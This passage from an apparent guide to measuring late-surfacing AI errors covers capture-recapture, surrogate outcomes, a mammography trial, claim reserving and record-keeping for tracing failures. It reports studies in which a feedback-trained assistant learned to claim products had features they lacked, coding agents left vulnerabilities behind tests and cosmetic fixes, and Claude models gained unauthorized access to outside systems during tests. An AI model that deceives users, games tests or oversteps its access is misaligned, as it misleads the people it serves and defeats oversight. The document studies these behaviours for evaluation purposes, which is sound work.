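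Suppose two engineers separately reread the riskiest 1,000 reports a year from the past two and a half years. These 2,500 reports contain 20 missed defects. One engineer finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second engineer found 6 of the first one's 12, so presumably finds about half of all defects. If 10 is half, there are 20 in total. Together the engineers have found 16, which leaves 4 that neither has found.

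El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same result from a two-by-two table. If the inspectors find defects independently of each other, then

found by neither = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both = 6 × 4 / 6 = 4

This formula can be biased when the numbers are small, and it fails if the reviewers have no finds in common, because it then divides by zero. A version by the statistician Chapman avoids both problems:

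total = (12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 19.4

In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, Chapman's version was the best of six for deciding whether a document needed another inspection. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses it to estimate how many patients are missing from two registers, and gives a formula for the 95 percent confidence interval. For the two engineers, the interval runs from 13.6 to 25.2, but the total can't be below 16 because they have already found that many.

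The method is most misleading when the reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose they again find 12 and 10 of the 20 defects, but 9 in common. Chapman's formula now gives 13.3, with an interval from 12.1 to 14.5. The reviewers have found 13 different defects, so the company would think it had found nearly all of them when 7 remain. The estimate also looks more precise than the earlier, more accurate one, because under the formula a large overlap indicates thorough reading.

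The estimate can be too low even if the engineers don't copy from each other. Suppose 10 of the 20 defects are easy to find and 10 are hard. Each engineer has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy defect and a 20 percent chance of finding each hard one. Each engineer then finds 11 defects on average, and they have about 8.5 in common. This gives an estimated total of 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14.

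Experience with real documents supports this. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that estimates for software documents tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates and propose correcting them with a factor based on experience. In epidemiology, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because researchers can't tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to AI agents' actions missing from logs, but so far only with synthetic data.

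The company should treat the estimate from the two engineers' reviews as a minimum and calculate how much it would change if the engineers tend to find the same defects. If the second engineer's odds of finding a defect are three times as high when the first has found it as when the first has missed it, the estimated number of defects that both missed is 12 instead of 4. Planted errors can help measure this dependence, because the tester knows how many of them both engineers missed. The dependence may be weaker if the engineers use different evidence, for example if one reads the text and the other looks at the inspection photographs.

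### Early signs of late harm

Rereading an old report works when the report contains the right answer. Suppose instead that the AI decides when each pipe needs its next inspection, and it picks five years for one of them. Whether that is too long depends on how fast the pipe will corrode, which the engineer can't find in the report. The company could send someone to measure the wall thickness after six months and use that as an early proxy for leaks. This costs more than rereading, but much less than waiting years for the leaks.

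Medical researchers call such a measurement a surrogate outcome. The biostatistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for surrogates in clinical trials in 1989. For the company's comparison of two AI versions, it would be

probability of a leak, given the wall thickness and the AI version = probability of a leak, given the wall thickness alone

Two pipes with the same wall thickness should be equally likely to leak, whichever version scheduled their inspections. Wall thickness has to reflect every way the choice of version affects leaks, so it isn't enough that thin pipes leak more often than thick ones.

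Suppose the six-month survey finds 10 dangerously thin pipes under the old version and 4 under the new one. But the new version postpones inspections of 12 pipes with cracked welds, which a thickness gauge doesn't detect. If all these pipes eventually leak, the number of leaks rises from 10 to 16 even though the proxy improved by 60 percent. The condition fails because pipes with sound walls leak more often under the new version.

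The company would need leak records for both versions to check the condition directly, and by the time it has them, it may be using a third version. A proxy that was reliable for earlier versions can fail for a later one that makes a different kind of mistake. Measuring several early signs, chosen from the worksheet's list of ways a pipe can fail, is therefore safer than relying on the one that best predicted leaks in the past.

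### Code that passes its tests

Software developers use a proxy of this kind whenever they accept code because it passes its tests. A security hole can remain in such code for years, until an attacker finds it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such vulnerabilities in code written by AI agents. They gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid runs.

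The researchers first checked that the code was syntactically valid and passed the available functional tests. They then ran a security scanner and calculated a risk score, which was higher when, for example, user input could reach a dangerous command. These checks flagged 252 pieces of code that had passed the functional tests. A manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures, or 17 percent of all runs.

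In one task, the original program built a system command from outside input, so an attacker could add their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed. In 42 of the 170 cases, the agent likewise kept an unsafe function from the original code. In 52, it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it added a defense that an attacker could get around. These incomplete defenses had the highest average risk score of the three main categories. They may also be the hardest for a reader to notice, because the code appears to deal with the problem.

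Several of the systems included an AI reviewer, but it rarely flagged the vulnerability in the confirmed cases. Comparing the systems' answers wouldn't have helped much either, because in 107 of the 170 cases, at least three systems had left the same type of weakness in the same task. All the systems used the same model and similar prompts, so it's unclear how much of this overlap came from the model and how much from the tasks.

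The 17 percent figure is not a general rate for AI-written code, because the researchers chose tasks to reveal different kinds of failure and GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models. The count also leaves out any vulnerability that neither the scanner nor the risk score flagged. The explanation for the failures is less likely to be outdated, since a test that uses only harmless inputs gives the same result for safe and unsafe code, whoever wrote it.

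The pipe company has a similar weakness if it checks only whether each defect report has an order. An order to repaint a pipe that needs a new section would pass. To find such errors, someone has to compare a sample of orders with the defects they are supposed to repair.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

People's ratings are another common proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. The raters usually judge an answer before they have acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing raters a simulated outcome first helps.

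The main example was a shopping assistant. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about three products only by asking the assistant. The true benefit to the customer is −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and between 0 and 1 for buying a product with the feature, depending on how close its price is to the lowest available. A larger language model simulated the customer and provided the training feedback. Each type of task had 10,000 training comparisons.

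When this simulated customer gave feedback immediately after the conversation, training raised the customer's satisfaction but lowered the true benefit below zero. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the other version, the customer gave feedback only after making a decision and learning from a simulation whether the product met the requirement. Training then raised both satisfaction and true benefit.

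Liang and colleagues tested the trained assistants on 200 people, half of whom used each version.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

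The first row shows how a surrogate can fail. People gave both assistants almost the same immediate rating, but one left them much worse off. The ratings correlated significantly with the true benefit only for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes. A company that had validated the ratings on that assistant would have been wrong to trust them for the other.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said. The assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes. The same condition should hold when evaluators simulate outcomes for other purposes. If the pipe company asked a model to predict leaks from the AI's own summaries, a summary that left out the rust would produce a reassuring prediction. The simulation should start from the inspector's original report instead.

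The shopping outcomes were also easy to simulate because a table listed each product's features, whereas nobody has such a table for how a pipe will corrode over three years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages may need other forms of simulation.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, use a language model to predict the consequences of a piece of advice. It lists events that could follow from the advice, then events that could follow from those, and labels each with its likelihood, severity and time scale. It also describes how different groups of people might be affected. The model that gave the advice then revises it. They report an improvement of more than 20 percent on a new set of 100 prompts whose harms aren't obvious. The revised answers also won more than 70 percent of comparisons, on average, on three existing safety benchmarks.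 These results measure the quality of the answers, and the researchers did not check whether the predicted events would happen.

Later work gives reasons to be careful with such predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many AI agents tended not to use a simulator even when it would have helped. When they did use one, they often considered only one future or overrode the result with their own overconfident reasoning. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that much of the benefit of imagining outcomes came from restating what the agent already knew, and recommends comparing simulations with a placebo. At the pipe company, one group of reports could go to an AI that predicts what will happen to the pipe, and another to an AI that only summarizes the report again. If both find the same number of missed defects,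 the prediction has added nothing.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings from a single conversation also miss harms that build up over many conversations, such as growing dependence on the AI. They want developers to measure outcomes over days, weeks or longer, including regret and progress toward people's goals.

A company with old records can sometimes use real events instead of the simulation. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of past events to AI agents and scores their commitments against what happened. The pipe company could give a new model the inspection reports from five years ago. On average, 81 percent of the defects that the AI missed then have leaked by now, so the company could check whether the new model would have opened orders for those defects.

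## Following outputs to their outcomes and counting errors not yet surfaced

To replay five-year-old reports, the pipe company has to know which pipes have leaked since. That means linking each report to what later happened to the equipment, which is much easier if the company plans for it before the first report comes in. Even with good records, a count of the leaks so far will underestimate the number of errors, because most of the recent errors haven't caused a leak yet.

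### Designing a follow-up study

To find out whether the AI misses fewer defects than the engineers who used to sort the reports, the company should first write down which late outcome it will count, such as a leak within two years of an inspection. If staff choose the definition after seeing the results, they can easily pick one that favors the AI, perhaps by leaving out small leaks.

The definition of the outcome also has to stay the same throughout. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, give sepsis prediction models as an example. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically under the new one. A trial that ran through the change would have measured a different outcome at the end than at the start.

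Every report and every leak record needs to include the pipe's number, so that staff can match reports to leaks regardless of what the AI decided or what cause the repair crew wrote down.

The company also needs a comparison group to estimate how many leaks per year there would have been without the AI. Earlier years are a poor comparison because the pipes have aged since. It is better to randomly assign half of the reports to the AI and half to the engineers during the same months.

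Such a study has to be large. Suppose the AI misses 5 percent of defects, the engineers miss 10 percent, and no other check catches what they miss. Each group's reports contain about 100 defects a year, so the AI misses about 5 and the engineers about 10. About half of these leak within two years. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the company needs about 25 leaks in the AI group and 49 in the engineers' group. That takes ten years of reports, so the company would have to pool its data with other companies.

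Some pipes will drop out of the study, for example when the company sells a site or a crew replaces a pipe for another reason. If staff record these pipes as "no leak", the leak rate will look too low. Staff should instead count each pipe only for the time in which they would have heard of a leak, and compare leaks per 1,000 pipe-years. This works if the lost pipes were as likely to leak as the others. If crews tend to replace the worst-looking pipes, the rate will still look too low. Small losses matter because the whole comparison depends on a handful of leaks, and losing 1 percent of the reports means losing 100 per group each year.

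### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, did all this on a large enough scale. Its late outcome was interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that were visible on the images but that the readers missed.

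In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues studied women who came to four sites in southwest Sweden for their routine mammogram. The image archive randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups after the images were taken, so neither she nor the person taking them could influence the choice. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI, which is the European standard. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists saw the scores and, for the riskier examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

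The radiologists knew which group's images they were reading. Before each session, they rolled a die to choose the group, so nobody could pick the easier one.

Because the AI would save a lot of work, the researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers with it. They calculated that they needed 100,000 women to have at least an 80 percent chance of showing that the increase was no larger than that. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. For this check they matched the women with the regional cancer registry and, because the registry receives its reports late, also reviewed the patient records of every woman the radiologists had called back.

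*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers excluded 19 from the analysis. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
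|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The upper end is below the 20 percent limit, so the trial showed that the AI-supported readings were not much worse on this outcome. It did not show that they were better, so ecancer's statement that the AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 percent goes too far. If the true reduction is 12 percent, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80 percent chance of confirming it.

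The difference in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, and the rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups. But this share can exaggerate the benefit. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later or never have caused harm, but each one still raises the share found at screening. If doctors had found as many cancers per woman in the AI group as in the control group, the AI group's 82 interval cancers would imply a share of 77 percent instead of 80.5.

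Lång and colleagues had already raised this concern at the safety check, when the AI group had 60 cancers that had not invaded the surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group. Some such cancers never become dangerous. An AI at the pipe company could similarly improve its score by ordering repairs for shallow scratches, which is a good reason to count leaks as well as defects found.

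The final results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first women had their images taken and three years after the last.

### Late harms that nobody could have prevented

Some interval cancers aren't screening errors, because the tumor grew between two screenings or was invisible on the mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier images of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss program. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 women (31 percent) and none in the other 82, even though they were looking for them. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the share with visible signs was 20 to 30 percent.

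This makes an improvement hard to see. If a quarter of the 93 interval cancers in the Swedish control group, about 23, were visible misses, an AI that halved those misses and changed nothing else would lower the total by 12 or 13 percent. The trial measured a reduction of about that size, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm that fewer visible misses explain it.

The pipe company has the same problem, because some leaks come from corrosion that began after the inspection. For each leak, someone has to read the old report and decide whether it described the defect. A reader who knows the pipe leaked will tend to find warnings in vague sentences. It would help to mix in reports from pipes that are still sound, and to hide from the reader which reports are which and who sorted them.

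### When the AI is out of date before the result arrives

Fosset and colleagues object that a conventional trial is too slow for AI, because developers may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends. This happened in the Swedish trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results.

One solution is to keep the old inputs and run the new version on them. Lång and colleagues planned for this by storing the trial's images with the outcomes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran different versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018, so all the outcomes were already known. Version 1.7 gave its highest risk score to 87.1 percent of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, and version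 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent.

The new version did no better on interval cancers. It gave the highest score to 89 of 200, and the old version gave it to 90. Although the totals were nearly equal, 23 cancers rose to the highest score and 24 dropped from it. An update can therefore leave the error rate unchanged while replacing many of the errors with new ones. If the pipe company updates its AI, it can't assume that the new version will miss the same kinds of defect, even if it misses just as many.

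Replay can't show what people would have done with the new scores. The new version also gave the highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had called back and found healthy (31 percent instead of 25), and Larsen and colleagues say the effect on false alarms in practice is unknown. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), which the British authorities have since replaced, set sensible limits on using such comparisons in place of a new trial. A new AI might not need its own trial if it was at least as accurate as the old one on the same women and found about the same kinds of cancer. But under the guidance, this indirect evidence was often inappropriate where the AI and the human readers substantially influence each other.

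Stored inputs may also differ from current ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI flagged 25 percent of the interval cancers among 115,973 stored British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers ran it on new examinations at 12 sites, without letting it affect decisions, the scores had shifted and the threshold needed resetting.

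If the AI files the reports without anyone's help, the pipe company can learn more from a replay than the hospitals can. No human reader can react differently to the new version, so the replay shows almost directly which orders that version would have opened. The company would still need a live comparison for the engineer's doubtful cases.

Another option is to use an early proxy that means the same thing for every version, such as wall thickness after six months, as long as it also predicts leaks under the new version. Fosset and colleagues recommend monitoring both the model's technical performance and outcomes. A model can stay accurate but stop helping, for instance because doctors no longer act on its alerts. Outcomes would eventually reveal this, but they come late, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the AI caused the change.

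### How many errors have surfaced so far

A company that can't wait for all the outcomes can still correct for the delay. Suppose the pipe company has no cross-check and no engineer, so every defect the AI misses stays in the plant. In the first year the AI misses 10 of 200 defects. By the end of that year, some of the ten have been there for almost twelve months and others for only a few days. With an average latency L of 3 years and a period T of 1 year, the expected share that has surfaced is

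1 − (L/T) × (1 − e^(−T/L)) = 1 − 3 × (1 − e^(−1/3)) = 0.15

This is the formula for the cross-check's unavailability, with the latency in place of the mean time between failures. On average only 1.5 of the ten missed defects have leaked, and a manager who divides the leaks by the 200 defects gets a miss rate of 0.75 percent. The true rate is 5 percent. To correct the count, the company divides it by the expected share:

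estimated errors = errors surfaced / expected share surfaced = 1.5 / 0.15 = 10

The leaks will also become more frequent for several years, even if the AI never gets worse.

| Year | Defects missed that year | Leaks that year | Dormant errors at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.6 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.8 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 28.9 |

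Someone who looks only at the third column would think that the AI is deteriorating. In fact the stock of dormant errors is filling up, and it levels off when as many defects leak each year as the AI misses:

steady stock = errors per year × average latency = 10 × 3 = 30

The same rule gives the average number of customers in a shop, which is arrivals per hour times the average hours each customer stays. It requires only a constant error rate and a constant average latency, not an exponential distribution. If the company's cross-check misses one defect every two years and the average latency is three years, the steady stock of defects yet to surface is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5.

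The corrected estimate for a single year is very uncertain. With 1.5 leaks expected, there is a 22 percent chance of none, in which case the estimate is zero. There is also a 19 percent chance of three or more, which would give an estimate of at least 20. The company could wait another year, by which time 39 percent of the first year's errors should have surfaced, or combine the count with other evidence.

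### The method insurers use

Insurers routinely have to make this correction. A worker may fall ill years after an exposure, or a driver may report an accident months late, but the insurer has to set aside the money now. Insurers call such losses "incurred but not reported". Friedland's textbook for actuaries, *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (2010), notes that the final cost of some insured events may remain unknown for years, possibly decades.

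Friedland also describes how an insurer that underestimates these losses can lower its prices, attract more customers, and end up with even more policies that don't cover their costs. The pipe company could make a similar mistake if it saw a miss rate of 0.75 percent after a year, dismissed the engineer and gave the AI more kinds of report to sort.

The standard tool is a table called a run-off triangle. Each row is a year in which losses occurred, and each column shows how many of those losses the insurer had heard about after a given delay. The recent rows are incomplete, so the actuary estimates their missing cells from how the older rows grew. OpenActTexts' *Chapter 14 Loss Reserving* explains the most widely used method for doing this, the chain ladder.

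In the invented table below, ten companies like the pipe company pool their records. Their AIs missed about 100 defects in each of the first three years. In the fourth year, a new model version missed 200. It is now the end of year 4. The numbers in italics are estimates.

| Year of the missed defects | Leaks by the end of that year | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
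| 1 | 14 | 38 | 55 | 68 |
| 2 | 17 | 41 | 59 | *73* |
| 3 | 13 | 37 | *53* | *66* |
| 4 | 30 | *79* | *114* | *141* |

In the three rows with both numbers, the count grew from the first column to the second by a factor of

(38 + 41 + 37) / (14 + 17 + 13) = 2.64

The next two factors are 1.44 and 1.24. For year 4, this gives 30 × 2.64 × 1.44 × 1.24, or about 141 leaks after three years. That is about twice the 68 leaks from year 1, so the new version is worse. Someone who compared only the leaks so far might conclude that it is an improvement, because only 30 from year 4 have surfaced.

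The companies don't need to know the average latency for this, since the older rows supply the pattern. But the table, and therefore the pattern, covers only three years. OpenActTexts assumes that nothing more follows after the last column, though it notes that actuaries can relax this assumption. The assumption would be wrong here because 31 percent of missed defects take more than three years to leak. Including them raises the estimate for year 4 from 141 to about 205.

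A single company with one or two leaks a year has too little data for a useful triangle. In that situation, actuaries often use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which adds the claims already reported to the number they expected in advance to be unreported. *Chapter 9* of the documentation for the chainladder-python software package shows the calculation. If planted errors suggest that the AI misses ten defects a year, the company expects 8.5 of them to be dormant at the end of the first year. With no leaks, the estimate is 0 + 8.5 = 8.5, whereas scaling up the leaks alone would give zero. With three leaks, it is 3 + 8.5 = 11.5 instead of 20.

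The estimate is steadier because it relies mostly on the earlier belief, so its accuracy depends on that belief. If a new version really misses 20 defects, the company should expect three leaks in the first year, and the method would still estimate 11.5. Planted errors or rereads of the new version's work would reveal the change much sooner.

### When nobody knows the latency

All of these corrections depend on how long errors take to surface. Averaging the delays of the leaks so far underestimates this time, because errors with long delays haven't leaked yet. After five years, the pipe company would have had about 26 leaks, with an average delay of 15 months. If it used 15 months instead of the true average of three years, it would expect 31 percent of the first year's errors to have surfaced by the end of that year. It would then estimate that year's errors at about 5 instead of 10, based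 on 1.5 leaks.

Statisticians call such a sample truncated. *Neural Marked Point Processes for Health Insurance Claims* (2026) gives the condition: a delay is visible only if it is no longer than the time between the event and today. The correction compares each delay with the longest one that anybody could have seen:

probability of a delay d, given that it is visible = f(d) / F(a)

Here f is the distribution of all delays, a is the time since the error, and F(a) is the share of delays no longer than a. If a report from a year ago led to a leak ten months later, the leak therefore counts as evidence of long delays, because no delay over twelve months could have been seen yet. *Statistical Learning of Trade Credit Insurance Network Data* (2025) tests a correction of this kind on claims whose full history was available. The delays visible at first were clearly shorter than those in the complete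 set, which the corrected model matched well.

The correction can't add information that isn't in the data. Suppose the AI misses 20 defects a year, not 10, and they take six years to leak on average, not three. The company would then expect 1.6 leaks in the first year instead of 1.5, a difference too small to detect. But the stock of dormant errors would eventually reach 120 instead of 30. Until the company has followed some errors for several years, it should calculate the stock for more than one average latency, using values that corrosion engineers consider plausible.

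A change in the latency is also easy to mistake for a change in the AI. If the company raises the pressure in its pipes and missed defects now leak after 1.5 years on average, about 2.7 of the ten leak in the first year. Dividing 2.7 by the old share of 15 percent gives 18 errors, so the AI appears to make almost twice as many errors as before. A change that slows the leaks would make it look better. The same problem arises in insurance. In simulations for *A Unified Micro-Model for Loss Reserves, IBNR and Unearned Premium Risk* (2025), halving the reporting delay cut the unreported share of losses by more than a quarter, while changing how long the insurer took to settle claims made almost no difference.

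For most uses of AI, nobody has good data on latency. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 publicly recorded AI incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved. For 865 of them, the records did not state when the harm began, so the researchers had to use the date a database gave for the incident. Even knowing when the harm began doesn't give the date of the faulty output. The companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, so the public records depend mainly on harms that somebody else noticed. An evaluator can't take a typical latency from such a database and apply it to a new system.

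### How long faults in AI-written code survive

Software is an exception, because projects keep a dated record of every change. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used these records to follow faults in code from five AI coding assistants. They collected 302,600 changes that the assistants wrote or helped write in 6,299 public projects, up to March 2026. They ran the same automatic checkers on the code before and after each change and identified 484,366 new issues.

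About 89 percent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6 percent were errors that could make a program fail, and 5 percent were security weaknesses. The researchers then looked for each issue in the project's latest version. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7 percent were still there.

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Share still in the code |
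|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

If developers removed issues at a constant rate, the older groups would have far fewer left. For example, if the issues in the newest group were six weeks old on average, a constant rate that removed 79 percent in that time would leave fewer than one in 10,000 after nine months. In fact, more than one in five remained. The groups come from different projects and periods, so they don't track any single batch over time. But the pattern suggests that developers remove many issues soon after they appear and leave many of the rest for a long time.

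A correction based on the early removals would therefore be badly wrong here. The pipe example assumes a constant rate for simplicity, and a company with real data should check whether that assumption fits.

Individual cases vary just as much. One piece of code silently ignored errors, and developers fixed it within hours. An undefined constant stayed for three weeks in software for Intel's depth cameras, and an undefined variable stayed for 42 days in the tool Firecrawl. Either could crash the program when it reached the faulty line. In December 2024, an assistant wrote a web request without a time limit, so the program may wait forever if the server doesn't answer. That request was still in the code when Liu and colleagues checked.

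Even these data don't measure latency in the strict sense. Many issues never do harm, and others disappear without anyone noticing, for example because a developer deletes the whole file. Liu and colleagues count issues that disappear this way as resolved, so the survival rate somewhat understates how many faults go unrepaired. In a sample they checked by hand, about 14 percent of the issues weren't real, and the automatic judgment of whether an issue had survived was right 85 percent of the time. Only about 6 percent of the changes were more than nine months old, so the study had little chance to observe faults that take years to surface.

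The 22.7 percent figure does not show that faults in AI-written code last longer than those in human-written code. Liu and colleagues left out a comparison with human-written code because developers often use AI without recording it, so a "human" group would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code. They cite earlier research in which code smells in human-written code also remained for a long time before anyone removed them. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab compared agents' lines of code with people's, but they measured how soon developers modified a line, whether or not it contained a fault.

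A fair comparison would take both kinds of change from the same projects and the same months, run the same checkers on them, and follow them for the same length of time. It would also need to count serious faults separately, since most of the faults behind the survival rates above are code smells. A company can do this with its own code if its developers record whether an AI wrote each change and which version of the AI they used.

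## Keeping records, tracing a late failure and recalling similar outputs

A rusted pipe may split years after an AI filed the inspection report on it. The pipe company then has to trace the leak back to that report and use the report to find other pipes with the same problem. Both steps depend on records that someone kept when the report was filed.

### From the leak back to the report

1. Find the output among the inspection reports on the leaking pipe.
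2. Recover the circumstances. These include the exact model version, the prompt, the report as the AI received it, the cross-check's log for that week and the name of anyone who reviewed the case.
3. Try to reproduce the error by running the same report through the same version many times.
4. Decide whether the error was isolated or systematic.
5. Search for other outputs made under the same conditions.
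6. Correct the wrong ones, starting with the pipes that could hurt someone.
7. Tell the people affected, such as site managers and anyone who has relied on the old decisions.

Replacing the model is no substitute for the last three steps, because a new model reads only new reports.

Suppose staff run the March report 20 times and the AI misses the defect 19 times. They then add a measured wall thickness to a copy, and the AI opens an order every time. The AI probably has a systematic weakness with reports that describe rust without a measurement.

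If the AI instead gets the report right in all 20 runs, the original error may have been due to chance. Those 20 runs rule out only a miss rate above 14 percent for that report, with 95 percent confidence. The AI may also have received different input at the time, for example if an attachment failed to load. If the error was due to chance, staff have no shared condition to search for and have to reread the riskiest reports.

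Tracing the first leak lets a company repair more pipes than waiting for a pattern. Suppose a change to the prompt made the AI miss ten defects within a few days. Each takes three years to leak on average, but the earliest of the ten leaks after an average of 3.6 months (3/10 of a year). A company that traces this leak can still repair the other nine pipes. If it waits for the fourth leak, which comes after about 17 months on average, only six are left to repair.

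### Searching for outputs with the same fault

Suppose the AI version that misread the March report has been in use for 18 months and has filed about 29,700 reports as needing no action. A text search finds 600 of these that mention rust or thinning but give no thickness. An engineer can reread those 600 in 60 hours, while rereading them all would take almost 3,000. The search will miss a report in which the inspector wrote "flaking" instead, so staff should take the search terms from real reports. They should also reread a few reports processed before this version was introduced, because earlier versions may have had the same weakness.

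A search can also miss failures because the list of records to search is incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

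Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A quick filter followed by a more careful reading is a sensible way to search so many records, but any record the filter drops is never read carefully. Finding the four known incidents is a useful but weak check. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all four, and the people who designed this one already knew about them. The second stage also used a Claude model to judge other Claude models, and it may overlook the same problems they do. Staff at the pipe company could plant a few known missed defects among the old reports before searching,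 then count how many the search finds.

### Correcting the outputs and telling people

When staff correct an old decision, they should keep the original and add the new one beside it. If they overwrite "no action" with "order", nobody can later count the AI's errors or trace the next leak. They also need to look for copies of the wrong decision, which may have gone into the yearly defect statistics, the AI's stored memory or a set of examples for training the next model.

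Telling people too early can cause harm, as it did when England's breast screening programme wrote to many women who should not have received a letter. The pipe company can avoid some of this harm by deciding exactly what counts as a missed defect before it writes to anyone. But if a pipe might injure someone, the company shouldn't wait for a complete list. It can shut that line the same day and notify the other sites once the engineer has finished rereading.

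### What to record when the AI reads a report

The company has to record some things immediately, because nobody can reconstruct them three years later.

| Record | Use after a leak | Can staff recover it years later? |
|---|---|---|
| Report number and pipe number | Links the leak to the output | Sometimes, by searching job sheets |
| The report exactly as the AI received it, with attachments | Shows whether the AI had the information | Only if the original and the software that converted it both survive |
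| Exact model version, prompt and settings | Allows a rerun and a search for similar outputs | Only if someone dated every change |
| Stored memory, web pages and other material the AI used | May explain an error that a rerun does not reproduce | Usually not, because they change |
| The AI's own answer and what the software stored | Distinguishes a wrong answer from a missing one filed as "no action" | No |
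| The cross-check's result and the number of reports it compared | Shows whether the cross-check was working | No |
| The reviewer, what they saw and what they decided | Shows whether anyone read the report, and which others they read | Only from memory |

A product name alone doesn't identify the model version. Each version of the prompt needs to be stored only once, as long as every output is labeled with its prompt's version number.

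These records often sit in different places. The pipe company's reports are in the inspection system, the AI's answers in the supplier's log, the orders in the maintenance system and the flags in a mailbox. If each system uses its own reference numbers, staff may have every record and still be unable to connect them. The simplest fix is to attach the report number to all of these records, not just to the orders.

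Practitioners describe the same difficulty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. It lists fragmented logging across distributed systems as a barrier to monitoring. Logs from components that run separately are hard to collect in one place, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many agents at the same instant. One participant asked whether there was any way to backtrack once harm had occurred.

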